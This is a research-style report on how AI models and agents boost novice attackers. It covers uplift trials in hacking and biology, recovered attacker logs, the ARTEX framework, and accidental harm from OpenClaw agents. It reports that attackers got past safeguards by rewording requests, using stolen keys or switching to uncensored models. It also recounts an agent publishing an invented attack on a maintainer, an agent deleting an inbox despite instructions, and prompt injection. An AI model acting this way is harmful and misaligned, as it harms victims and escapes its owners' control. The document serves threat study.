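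In one case, a model found and used the progress that a different model had already made on the same system. Sperisen and colleagues infer that a company which only half cleans up after a break-in may make the next one faster and cheaper. (It also means that not every run started from scratch, so the $20 may be a little too low.)

The researchers ran the agent themselves in the retest, so it wasn't another uplift trial. A real novice might fail to install the agent or not notice that it had stopped working. The models were also newer than those in the first trial, and they could now act instead of only giving advice. To separate these two effects, RAND would have to test the same model both as a chatbot and as an agent. But almost nobody had completed the harder challenges before, so the overall improvement is too large to attribute to chance.

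Anthropic could also have noticed the attacks and blocked the account. An attacker might avoid that by using GLM-5.2, which did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. But GLM-5.2 needs a server, and nobody has repeated RAND's retest with a model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

### From helping a person to replacing the skill

Someone using a chatbot has to know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer, type in the commands and make sense of the errors. Suppose a novice gets perfect advice on a ten-step attack but carries out each step correctly only 80% of the time. The chance of completing all ten is

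0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, or about 11%.

Now suppose an agent is no more reliable at each step, but notices every failure and tries once more, with the same chance of success. It completes each step 96% of the time and all ten steps about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). A patient expert could do the same, but a novice often can't, because finding out why a step failed takes skill.

An uplift trial with a chatbot measures how well a person and a model work together. When an agent can do the whole task, the person's skill hardly matters, and a novice's chance of success approaches the agent's own. Tests of hacking agents without human participants are therefore much better evidence about novices than they used to be. The number of people who can carry out an attack also depends less on how many understand it and more on how many can install an agent, afford to run it and find a model that will comply.

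This applies only to work that an agent can do on a computer. In a laboratory, the model still depends on the person's hands.

### Biology in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial for Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. For eight weeks, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

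In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The paper notes that with numbers this small, one or two lucky participants can change the result.

The AI group did better on intermediate results. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In growing human cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but a fourfold benefit is very unlikely for models of that generation.

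This result surprised the experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They forecast that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Novices in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Those with AI thought less of AI by the end than they had in the second week, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

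### Biology on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those who also had language models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87.

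| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virus experiments | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Laboratory methods for human pathogens | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Splitting a DNA sequence into pieces (coding task) | 17% | 78% | no figure |
| Long virology design task | 58% | 53% | no figure |

In the last task, the researchers gave every novice the scientific paper that contained the main method, and the benefit of AI disappeared. Much of AI's value in the other tasks may therefore have come from helping novices find the right information. This is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

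The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. Some novices apparently distrusted correct answers or didn't know how to get them. This supports the argument about agents, since removing an untrained person from the work can improve the result.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the novices with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and they conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. But many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory science, and there is little reason for a model to refuse those, so the figure is weaker evidence about openly harmful requests.

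### Why the two results differ

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Both trials used models of about the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so model quality can't explain the difference.

Manual skill is an obvious explanation, and the questions also mattered. Zhang's novices started with questions that experts had written in precise technical language, while participants in the laboratory had to work out for themselves what to ask and whether the answer made sense.

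A reanalysis of the laboratory trial by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND supports this second explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the task of assembling two pieces of DNA. Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right ingredients and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ingredients. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

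But many of the 56 had requested several ingredients, some right and some wrong. Their notebooks showed that only 33 used the right ones in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method. The models had often given them bad advice. If no one outside those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate for the practical part was 12 out of 29 (41%) instead of 12 out of 56 (21%).

The higher figure may be too high, because people who chose correctly were perhaps also more careful in the lab. Still, it means tacit knowledge explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect a new trial to find more uplift, but nobody has published a full-scale repeat.

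### Whether beginners gain the most

RAND's first trial hinted that AI helps beginners more than people with technical skills. Che, Poveda and colleagues focused on beginners in *Script Kiddie Uplift*. ("Script kiddie" is hackers' slang for someone who relies on others' attack programs.) They designed eight simple attacks, divided each into small steps and tested ten models from mid-2025. The models rarely refused individual steps, even when they identified the danger in a separate test, and most wrote working code.

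Che and colleagues then had 38 novices make 101 attempts at the attacks. Those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average than those without it, with a plausible range from 0.16 to 1.71 steps. In a second analysis, which compared the results task by task, a randomly chosen person with the code had an estimated 59% chance of outdoing one without it, where 50% would mean no effect. That result wasn't statistically significant, probably because there were only eight tasks.

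Weaker participants gained the most, closing on average 47% of the gap to the best. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once have often been unlucky and tend to do better next time with or without help.

AI seemed to help skilled teams more than novices in a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a company that sells security training. The contest had 36 challenges, and 120 teams used AI agents while 958 did not. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many challenges as teams without AI, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than similar teams without AI, often because their agents got stuck in loops and nobody knew how to stop them.

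Another measure from the same contest shows the opposite pattern. AI-assisted teams solved 3.2 times as large a share of the challenges across all active participants, but only 1.7 times as large a share among the top 5% (27% against 16%). The company also didn't randomly assign teams to use AI, so those that did may have been more skilled or motivated from the start. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026), a later report on Hack The Box's benchmarks, notes that AI made teams faster but the top human team still solved more challenges.

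The results of the trials and the contest are probably consistent. Even a weak team in a hacking contest has usually had some practice, so the contest is weak evidence about complete novices. AI can give a beginner the first few steps of an easy attack and let an expert supervise several difficult ones at once. RAND's retest suggests that the expert's advantage shrinks when an agent can finish the task without supervision, but this held only for fairly old challenges.

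### Open-weight models and attack plans

Nearly all these experiments used hosted models. The main exception is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the American company Reflection AI published with its first open-weight model, Beam. The company recruited 20 people with no scientific education and gave ten of them Beam and the other ten Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Nobody did any laboratory work, and an expert graded the plans.

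Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 points for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support that because it had no control group without AI. The results are also not very reassuring, because one of the ten Kimi K3 users got a much better plan than everyone else, and an attacker needs only one good plan.

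The trial also didn't test what novices could do with a home computer, since Beam has 501 billion parameters and its weights take up about 250 GB even at 4 bits each. None of the trials described here gave novices a model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

A larger study of attack planning did have proper controls. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). One group used a model from the start, one had only public tools, and a third made a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes rated the model-assisted instructions as highly as an expert's, but the study confirmed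 a material benefit only for radiological attacks. A plan that experts rate highly may still fail in practice, because much can go wrong in carrying it out, as the laboratory trial shows.

### What the trials leave out

The trials take long enough that new models come out while they are running. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, writes that companies released four new frontier models during it, in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Hacking tests have become outdated just as quickly. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted route for an attacker (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models were GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). RAND's participants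 had used models more than a year older than these.

Most of the hacking targets were also undefended, as in AISI's July tests. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, who might have AI of their own.

Volunteers also differ from attackers. They don't want to harm anyone, and a real attacker could practise with a model for months. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask the model what had gone wrong. But the participants had free equipment and materials, legal permission and no fear of arrest. Righetti says it isn't yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

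### A trial that would settle the dispute

The most useful trial for hacking would randomly assign novices to four groups and have them all attack the same simulated company while a security team defends it.

| Tools | What the group would show |
|---|---|
| Internet only | How many novices succeed without AI |
| Modified model on a 24 GB card, used as a chatbot | What advice from a home model adds |
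| The same modified model, used as an agent | What the ability to act adds |
| Frontier hosted agent with its normal safeguards | Whether a stronger but supervised model helps more |

Participants should install the software themselves, because that is now part of the skill an attack requires. Adding a smaller number of trained hackers to each group would show whether agents close the gap between beginners and experts.

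The trial would need to be much larger than RAND's. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people. To detect a rise from 5% to 15%, that is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01, or about 137 people per group and roughly 550 novices in all. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, each group would need about 430.

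If novices with the home agent broke in far more often than those with only the internet, the people who worry about wide access would be right about hacking. If only the hosted agent helped, the capability lag would be protecting the public from home users, but only for as long as it lasted. If neither agent helped, the sceptics would have strong evidence that defended targets are still beyond novices. Both sides should say before the experiment how large a difference would change their minds.

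A biological version could repeat the laboratory trial with current models and the same harmless virus, adding a group that uses a model small enough to run at home. The original trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti says adding another model is fairly simple once the participants are in place.

Either trial would soon be out of date, so Righetti proposes a new one about every six months. Researchers could also compare each new model with an older one, as in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). In that pilot, people using Claude Fable 5 to make a program run faster needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. Regular testing after release works for hosted models because a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial goes badly, but an open-weight model has to be tested before release because its developer can't reliably add safeguards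 afterward.

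## What low-skilled attackers have done with AI so far

Some attackers accidentally leave records, and a few of these show, message by message, what a person asked an AI to do and what it did. Trials with volunteers can't show what real attackers do with AI. The best-documented cases all involve hacking.

### More than 1,000 recovered sessions

In 2026, the owner of a server discovered that an intruder was using it to attack other people. Before cleaning the machine, the owner copied the intruder's working folder and gave it to OALABS, a security research group. The folder held more than 1,000 sessions with two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both agents relied on hosted models at least a generation old, which OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* identifies as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

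The logs contain records of break-ins at at least 14 companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker gave Claude instructions as vague as "recon this". Claude then looked for weak points, wrote the attack code, ran it, and collected passwords and data. The attacker mainly chose targets and claimed that the work was an authorised security test. Safeguards blocked Claude nine times and Codex once, but rewording the request usually got past them. Safeguards also blocked OALABS several times while it was using Claude to build a tool for reading the logs.

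Most of the attacker's blocked requests were about how to make money from the stolen data. He eventually got a report titled "Goldmine" that estimated what each company's data was worth, and a list of options for making money that included extortion and selling access. He also targeted Bitcoin wallets. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money, although he could have been paid without telling Claude.

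He was careless about his identity. He asked Claude to edit a CV that gave his full name, location and education, and later confirmed his home internet address to Claude. OALABS believes he is a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. His copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer whose server was hacked on 2 February, and his folder held other stolen copies.

This is the clearest public evidence that someone with little hacking skill can use an agent to break into companies. The attacker wasn't a complete beginner, since he could run agents remotely and regularly reused stolen ones. The count of 14 leaves out the companies he failed to break into, so it doesn't give a success rate.

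### Nine Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one or more attackers used two hosted AI systems, Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The company Gambit Security investigated the attack. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* describes a lone hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the attack to a small group.

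The stolen data included 195 million identity and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million can't be a count of living people.

This operator was probably much more skilled than the one in the OALABS case. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that the attacker combined manual techniques with AI. Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands on the agencies' computers, and the person or other tools ran the rest. The attacker wrote 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, which produced 5,317 commands. This ratio of about five commands per prompt suggests fairly close supervision. The case is better evidence that AI lets one capable person do the work of a team than that it lets a novice carry out such an attack.

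### ARTEX

ARTEX is an agent framework for testing the security of computer systems. A Chinese developer published it for free in July 2026, and criminals were using it by August. It has no model of its own, so each operator connects one. Several agents then look for weaknesses and exploit them. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once.

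In November, Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) offered a rare view from the attackers' side. The security company found 2,557 systems that were hosting ARTEX or had hosted it. Ten of them exposed their full databases by mistake, including the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, gives the costs and results of three campaigns.

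| Target | Duration | Cost of the model | What the agents found or took | What was usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for installing iPhone apps | 15 days | $700–1,500 | Over 300 certificates | 3 certificates |
| Cryptocurrency | 4 days | no figure | 230 findings | Nothing |
| Game accounts | 5 days | $180–360 | Over 190,000 logins | About 6,000 accounts |

A usable certificate cost between $233 and $500, and a working game account cost 3 to 6 cents. The game campaign targeted 13 sites that traded hacked accounts, so the attacker was stealing from other thieves, who may have been easier targets than a bank.

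In the cryptocurrency campaign, the operator set 292 objectives and gave no further instructions. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages, according to Gibson's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). Some agents mistook a website's reply for a completed transfer and reported thefts that hadn't happened. But the agents also overwrote files at a service that distributes iPhone apps, which could have let an attacker send users altered apps. The owners restored the original file.

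Operators in these campaigns mostly asked how the work was going. That doesn't prove they were novices, because an expert might also leave a capable agent alone. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that both states and criminals use ARTEX.

The FBI's alert links ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also describes an attack through the backup service of ConnectWise, a software company. The original alert said the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the text that the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced six days later mentions only attempted sign-ins. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) notes that most of the alert's case details come from companies. A second FBI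 notice in December named no victims and gave no count of incidents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October and said the attacks went against its purpose, but copies continued to spread. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and security teams, and some may have been counted more than once because the count was by internet address. Even so, the spread after the withdrawal shows that an agent framework is as hard to recall as a model's weights.

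Downloading such a tool is also risky for the attacker. One packaged copy of ARTEX, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor that a novice would be unlikely to notice and that gave outsiders control of the computer running it.

### How much skill still matters

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examines prompt logs and other files that hackers left exposed. The security group concludes that a hacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Novices could make working malicious tools but couldn't improve them much.

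One person with little understanding of programming used a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send it. The model began to object only after it had supplied the basic tool. A second person, whom Talos rates as a junior-to-intermediate security practitioner, had to ask how to run the code the model wrote. This operator's agent tried about 1.9 million passwords on one site without getting in.

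Experts have achieved much more with AI. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a malicious program that the company exposed in January 2026. It was so well made that analysts first attributed it to a team, but a single developer with deep security knowledge had produced its 88,000 lines of code in under a week with a commercial AI tool. A member of The Gentlemen, a ransomware gang that built a management tool with AI in three days, told others that "you still need to understand what you are doing", according to THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026).

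Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes instead that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. In one example, a French-speaking activist working alone targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. Claude helped develop the attack, but Anthropic can't easily tell from the finished work how much the activist already knew. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones.

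The two views are easier to reconcile if we set aside the question of how much AI adds to a person's abilities. Experts may achieve more with AI because they would have achieved more anyway. To show who gains most, Talos would need to know what each person could do without AI, which is rarely clear from logs. The OALABS case suggests that a novice can now get into poorly defended companies, but it is much weaker evidence that a novice can stay hidden or get paid.

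The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In June 2026, the month before ARTEX came out, Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that criminals used AI mainly to speed up routine tasks such as writing phishing messages and, contrary to expectations, had not taken up autonomous hacking.

### Which models offenders choose

Most of the evidence suggests that attackers mainly use hosted models. The hackers in the Talos study used mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). In July, Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* reported that attackers mostly used commercial models whose safeguards they had bypassed. A security company's report covered in The QLDR's *How AI is helping criminals target more victims online* found that people on hacking forums discuss ChatGPT far more than any other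 AI tool. However, forum discussion doesn't measure use, and ChatGPT is also the best-known AI tool among the general public.

Attackers don't need an account in their own name to use commercial models. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers offering access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to buyers who sometimes need help with basic setup. A French activist described by Anthropic ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. When a key is stolen, the rightful customer pays for the attacker's activity, which appears under that customer's name. This gives the attacker some of the anonymity of a local model and the ability of a much larger one, although the AI company can still see the requests and cancel the key.

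The ten exposed ARTEX systems mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Three had American models configured. Check Point saw safeguards intervene only with Claude Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. People can download DeepSeek models and run them privately, and neither Gibson nor Antipov specifies where these ones ran. The volume of work gives a clue. The certificate campaign processed 36 billion tokens in 15 days:

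36,000,000,000 ÷ (15 × 86,400 seconds) = about 28,000 tokens per second.

Most of these were probably input tokens, which a model processes faster than it generates output. Even so, no ordinary home computer could process them that fast, so this operator almost certainly used a hosted service or rented machines in a data centre. The cryptocurrency campaign averaged only about 485 tokens a second, which is weaker evidence of hosted or rented hardware.

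Criminals have tried local models, with disappointing results. Check Point Research found that forum members of all skill levels were looking into them in early 2026 to avoid moderation, bans and monitoring. Members estimated that a useful setup would cost $5,000 to $50,000, and a seller of hacking tools called local deployment "more of a burden than something productive". The developers of RAPTOR, a legitimate security framework, also found that local models often produced broken attack code, while commercial models produced working code for about three cents per flaw.

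Some of these complaints may already be out of date. Forum members were installing models such as WizardLM 33B and OpenHermes 2.5, both from 2023. Models that fit on a gaming graphics card in 2026 are far more capable. Forum opinion was still divided by spring. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) quotes one user who thought commercial models were effective and their restrictions easy to remove, and another who recommended running an open model to avoid monitoring.

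Some criminal services use open-weight models. EvilTokens, a phishing service, uses two Llama models alongside OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to automate business email fraud, according to daily.dev's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model can see no more of its use on a criminal's server than on a home computer, but customers of such a service don't run the model themselves.

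The closest known case to a novice attacking with a local model involves a Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos logs. The attacker gave an OpenClaw agent the persona of "Alex", a criminal hacker, and sent it after small apps that run inside Telegram. When the first model refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. At least once, the agent copied an app's database, with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal. Talos doesn't say whether the uncensored model ran locally. The operation also included custom Android apps and a cloned app with its own control panel, so the attacker may not have been a novice. None of the cases described here is a confirmed attack by a novice using a model on their own computer.

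### Sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation found that offenders who make sexual images of children, by contrast, prefer open models, which they can run offline. This finding concerns image generators, not the language models that write text and run agents.

One likely reason for the difference is that companies can recognise some requests more easily than others. An attempt to break into a network may look exactly like a legitimate security test, so a hacker can often persuade a hosted model to help. A request for a sexual image of a child can't be passed off as legitimate, so the company can refuse it and report the user. These offenders therefore lose little by using an open model, and they avoid a serious risk of arrest.

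If this explanation is right, hackers may also move to local models as those models improve or as companies that host models get better at stopping them. Local use isn't entirely hidden, since the foundation learned of the offenders' preference even though no company had logs of their requests. Hackers leave less evidence of local use, because a stolen database doesn't show which model was used to steal it.

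### The problem of unobserved local use

Because no company sees the requests to a local model, company reports will contain hosted cases whether or not local ones are common.

The logs that outsiders recover are somewhat better evidence. An agent framework usually stores its sessions on the machine where it runs, whichever model it calls. OALABS had the attacker's prompts because the agents ran on a hacked server, and a local model run through an agent there could have left similar files. But an attacker who runs everything on their own computer exposes nothing unless someone hacks it or the police seize it. Talos also drew much of its material from the prompt logs of tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, so its sample probably contained mostly hosted models. Check Point Research says the most capable criminals leave few traces on forums.

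We know of no attacks in which novices used local models, but how strongly this suggests that such attacks are rare depends on how often they would be discovered. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this. For 1,000 novice attackers, it gives the chance that we would hear of no attacks with local models if 2% of the novices used them, and if 30% did.

| Chance that any one local case becomes known | No known cases if 2% use local models | No known cases if 30% use local models |
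|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 74% |

In the first row, hearing of no cases is about 17 times as likely if local use is rare as if it is common, which would be strong evidence that it is rare. In the second row, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so hearing of no cases is almost no evidence. The second row is probably closer to the truth for hacking, because a case counts only if investigators catch the attacker, recover the software and publish which model it used and where it ran.

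The other explanation is that hackers use hosted models because these are better than local ones and easy enough to misuse. The OALABS logs, the trade in stolen keys and the complaints on forums all support this explanation, and it is the more likely one for most attacks so far. A hidden minority could still be running models at home, and it would probably include people with the most to lose from being seen.

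### Data that would separate the explanations

Police could provide the most direct evidence by recording which models were on each computer they seize in a hacking or fraud case, which ones the suspect had used, and whether the suspect also had accounts or stolen keys for hosted models. If many computers contained local models that suspects had used in attacks, local use would be common but hidden. If most contained only hosted agents, attackers would be choosing the better product. People who get caught are probably more careless than average, so police should separate suspects identified through an AI company's records from those identified in other ways, such as by tracing stolen money.

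Check Point could also extend its ARTEX study. Each installation has to store the address where it sends model requests, so researchers could report, for each of the ten exposed databases, whether that address belonged to an AI company, a rented server or a computer on the operator's own network. This would still miss people whose systems aren't exposed to the internet, but it would replace guesses based on the model's name.

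For a third test, investigators could track what happens after a company stops its hosted model from helping with a type of attack. Those attacks might become rarer, move to a more permissive hosted service or continue with local models. The ARTEX operator who gave up on Opus 5.5 switched to more permissive models, but it is unclear whether those were hosted or local. Repeating the police survey every six months would show whether the use of local models grows as they become more capable.

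## Harm from agents whose owners meant none

Personal agents may have many more careless owners than criminal ones. James Wilson, technology editor of the security news show Risky Business, comes close to this view in an article by Krebs on Security (2026). Wilson won't run OpenClaw without first isolating it from the rest of the computer and network, but thinks "a lot of people are just spinning this up on their laptop". The programmer Scott Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes owners who start an agent and come back a week later to see what it has done. He sees little difference between a few bad actors running swarms of agents and many owners failing to supervise theirs.

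The amount of accidental harm depends on how many agents are running and how often one does damage. Suppose 300,000 people each run one agent. If one agent in 1,000 seriously harms somebody each year, there would be 300 cases a year with no criminal involved. At one in 100,000, there would be three. The real rate is unknown, because the evidence consists mostly of individual cases and staged attacks.

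### The MJ Rathbun case

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. The change was for a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had written up the task for new programmers to practise on, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The project also requires a person who understands the code to take part in every contribution, so he closed the proposal.

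The agent then researched his earlier work and published a 1,100-word attack titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent called him insecure and prejudiced, presented invented details as fact and used personal information from the web. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. The maintainers decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth including, regardless of who wrote it.

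About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article and admitted the mistake. Shambaugh thinks he limited the damage by publishing his own account the same day, which he could do because he already knew how these agents worked.

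The owner came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the agent a social experiment to find out whether it could improve scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the real one) and had its own accounts. This protected the owner's data but not the people the agent dealt with. The owner also switched between models from several providers so that no company could see everything the agent did. The models therefore probably ran on the providers' computers, and the owner avoided much of the usual supervision without running a model locally.

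The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs, set its own reminders and blog about its work. Most of the owner's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Afterwards, the owner told the agent only that it should act more professionally. The owner didn't explain why the agent kept running for six more days.

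The agent's personality file, SOUL.md, described it as a "scientific programming God". The file contained instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not back down when right. It also prohibited being unpleasant or leaking private information, followed by the line "Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh found the file remarkably tame. Getting a model past its safeguards usually takes elaborate tricks, but this file was in plain English and contained no instruction to hurt anyone.

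He gives odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | The research and writing were too fast for a person; the agent worked day and night for 59 hours; it attacked nobody else |
| The owner ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The owner is anonymous, could send messages throughout and may have invented the published file |
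| A person wrote it and posed as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before; people often pose as bots on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

The 75% covers two possibilities. The owner may have written a combative file, or the agent may have made the file more combative by editing it. Shambaugh suspects that both happened to some extent. The default file invites the agent to update it, and the owner couldn't say when the lines about free speech and not backing down had appeared.

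Nobody has proved that the agent acted alone. Daniel Feenberg, in a reader comment on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), points out that we can't know this without seeing the prompt. The activity log also leaves open the possibility that someone directed the attack. The agent published it eight hours into the 59-hour run, and Shambaugh told the Casualty Actuarial Society that it took up only an hour or two of the run. Someone could have steered the agent for that long, even though nobody could have steered it the whole time. If the owner did order the attack, it was deliberate harassment and is weak evidence about harm from carelessness. Complete session records might settle the question, but only the owner or the several companies whose models the agent used could provide them.

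A better-established case is that of Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting the messages in her inbox, even though nobody had attacked it. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it.

Vague instructions seem to make such accidents more likely. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, give the example of an owner who asks an agent to "organize" old emails and finds that it has deleted many of them. They also cite an audit of an early version of OpenClaw, which behaved safely in 58.9% of tests overall but in none of those where the user's intention was ambiguous.

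### Control pages open to the internet

An agent can also do harm because an outsider has taken control of it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes threats to the agent from threats through it. An attacker may want the owner's data or want to use the agent against other people.

The simplest way to break into an agent is through the web page where its owner manages it. If the owner sets the page up wrongly, anyone on the internet can open it. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of pages exposed this way in a quick search early in 2026. That is a small share of all installations, but a quick search would have missed many. A visitor to one of these pages could read months of private messages and every password and access key the agent used. They could also write to the owner's contacts, and change or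 hide messages before the owner saw them.

A page could be vulnerable even if it wasn't open to everyone. In early versions, an owner who clicked a malicious link could unknowingly send the attacker the code that gives access to the agent. The attacker could then run any command on the owner's computer. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws in OpenClaw, according to IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator. More than 100 were high severity and more than 10 were critical. OpenClaw's developers have fixed many of them, but owners are protected only if they install the fixes.

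### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

An attacker who can't reach the control page can put an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Willison argues that an agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, encounters text from strangers and can send information out. An agent that answers its owner's email meets all three conditions, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta".

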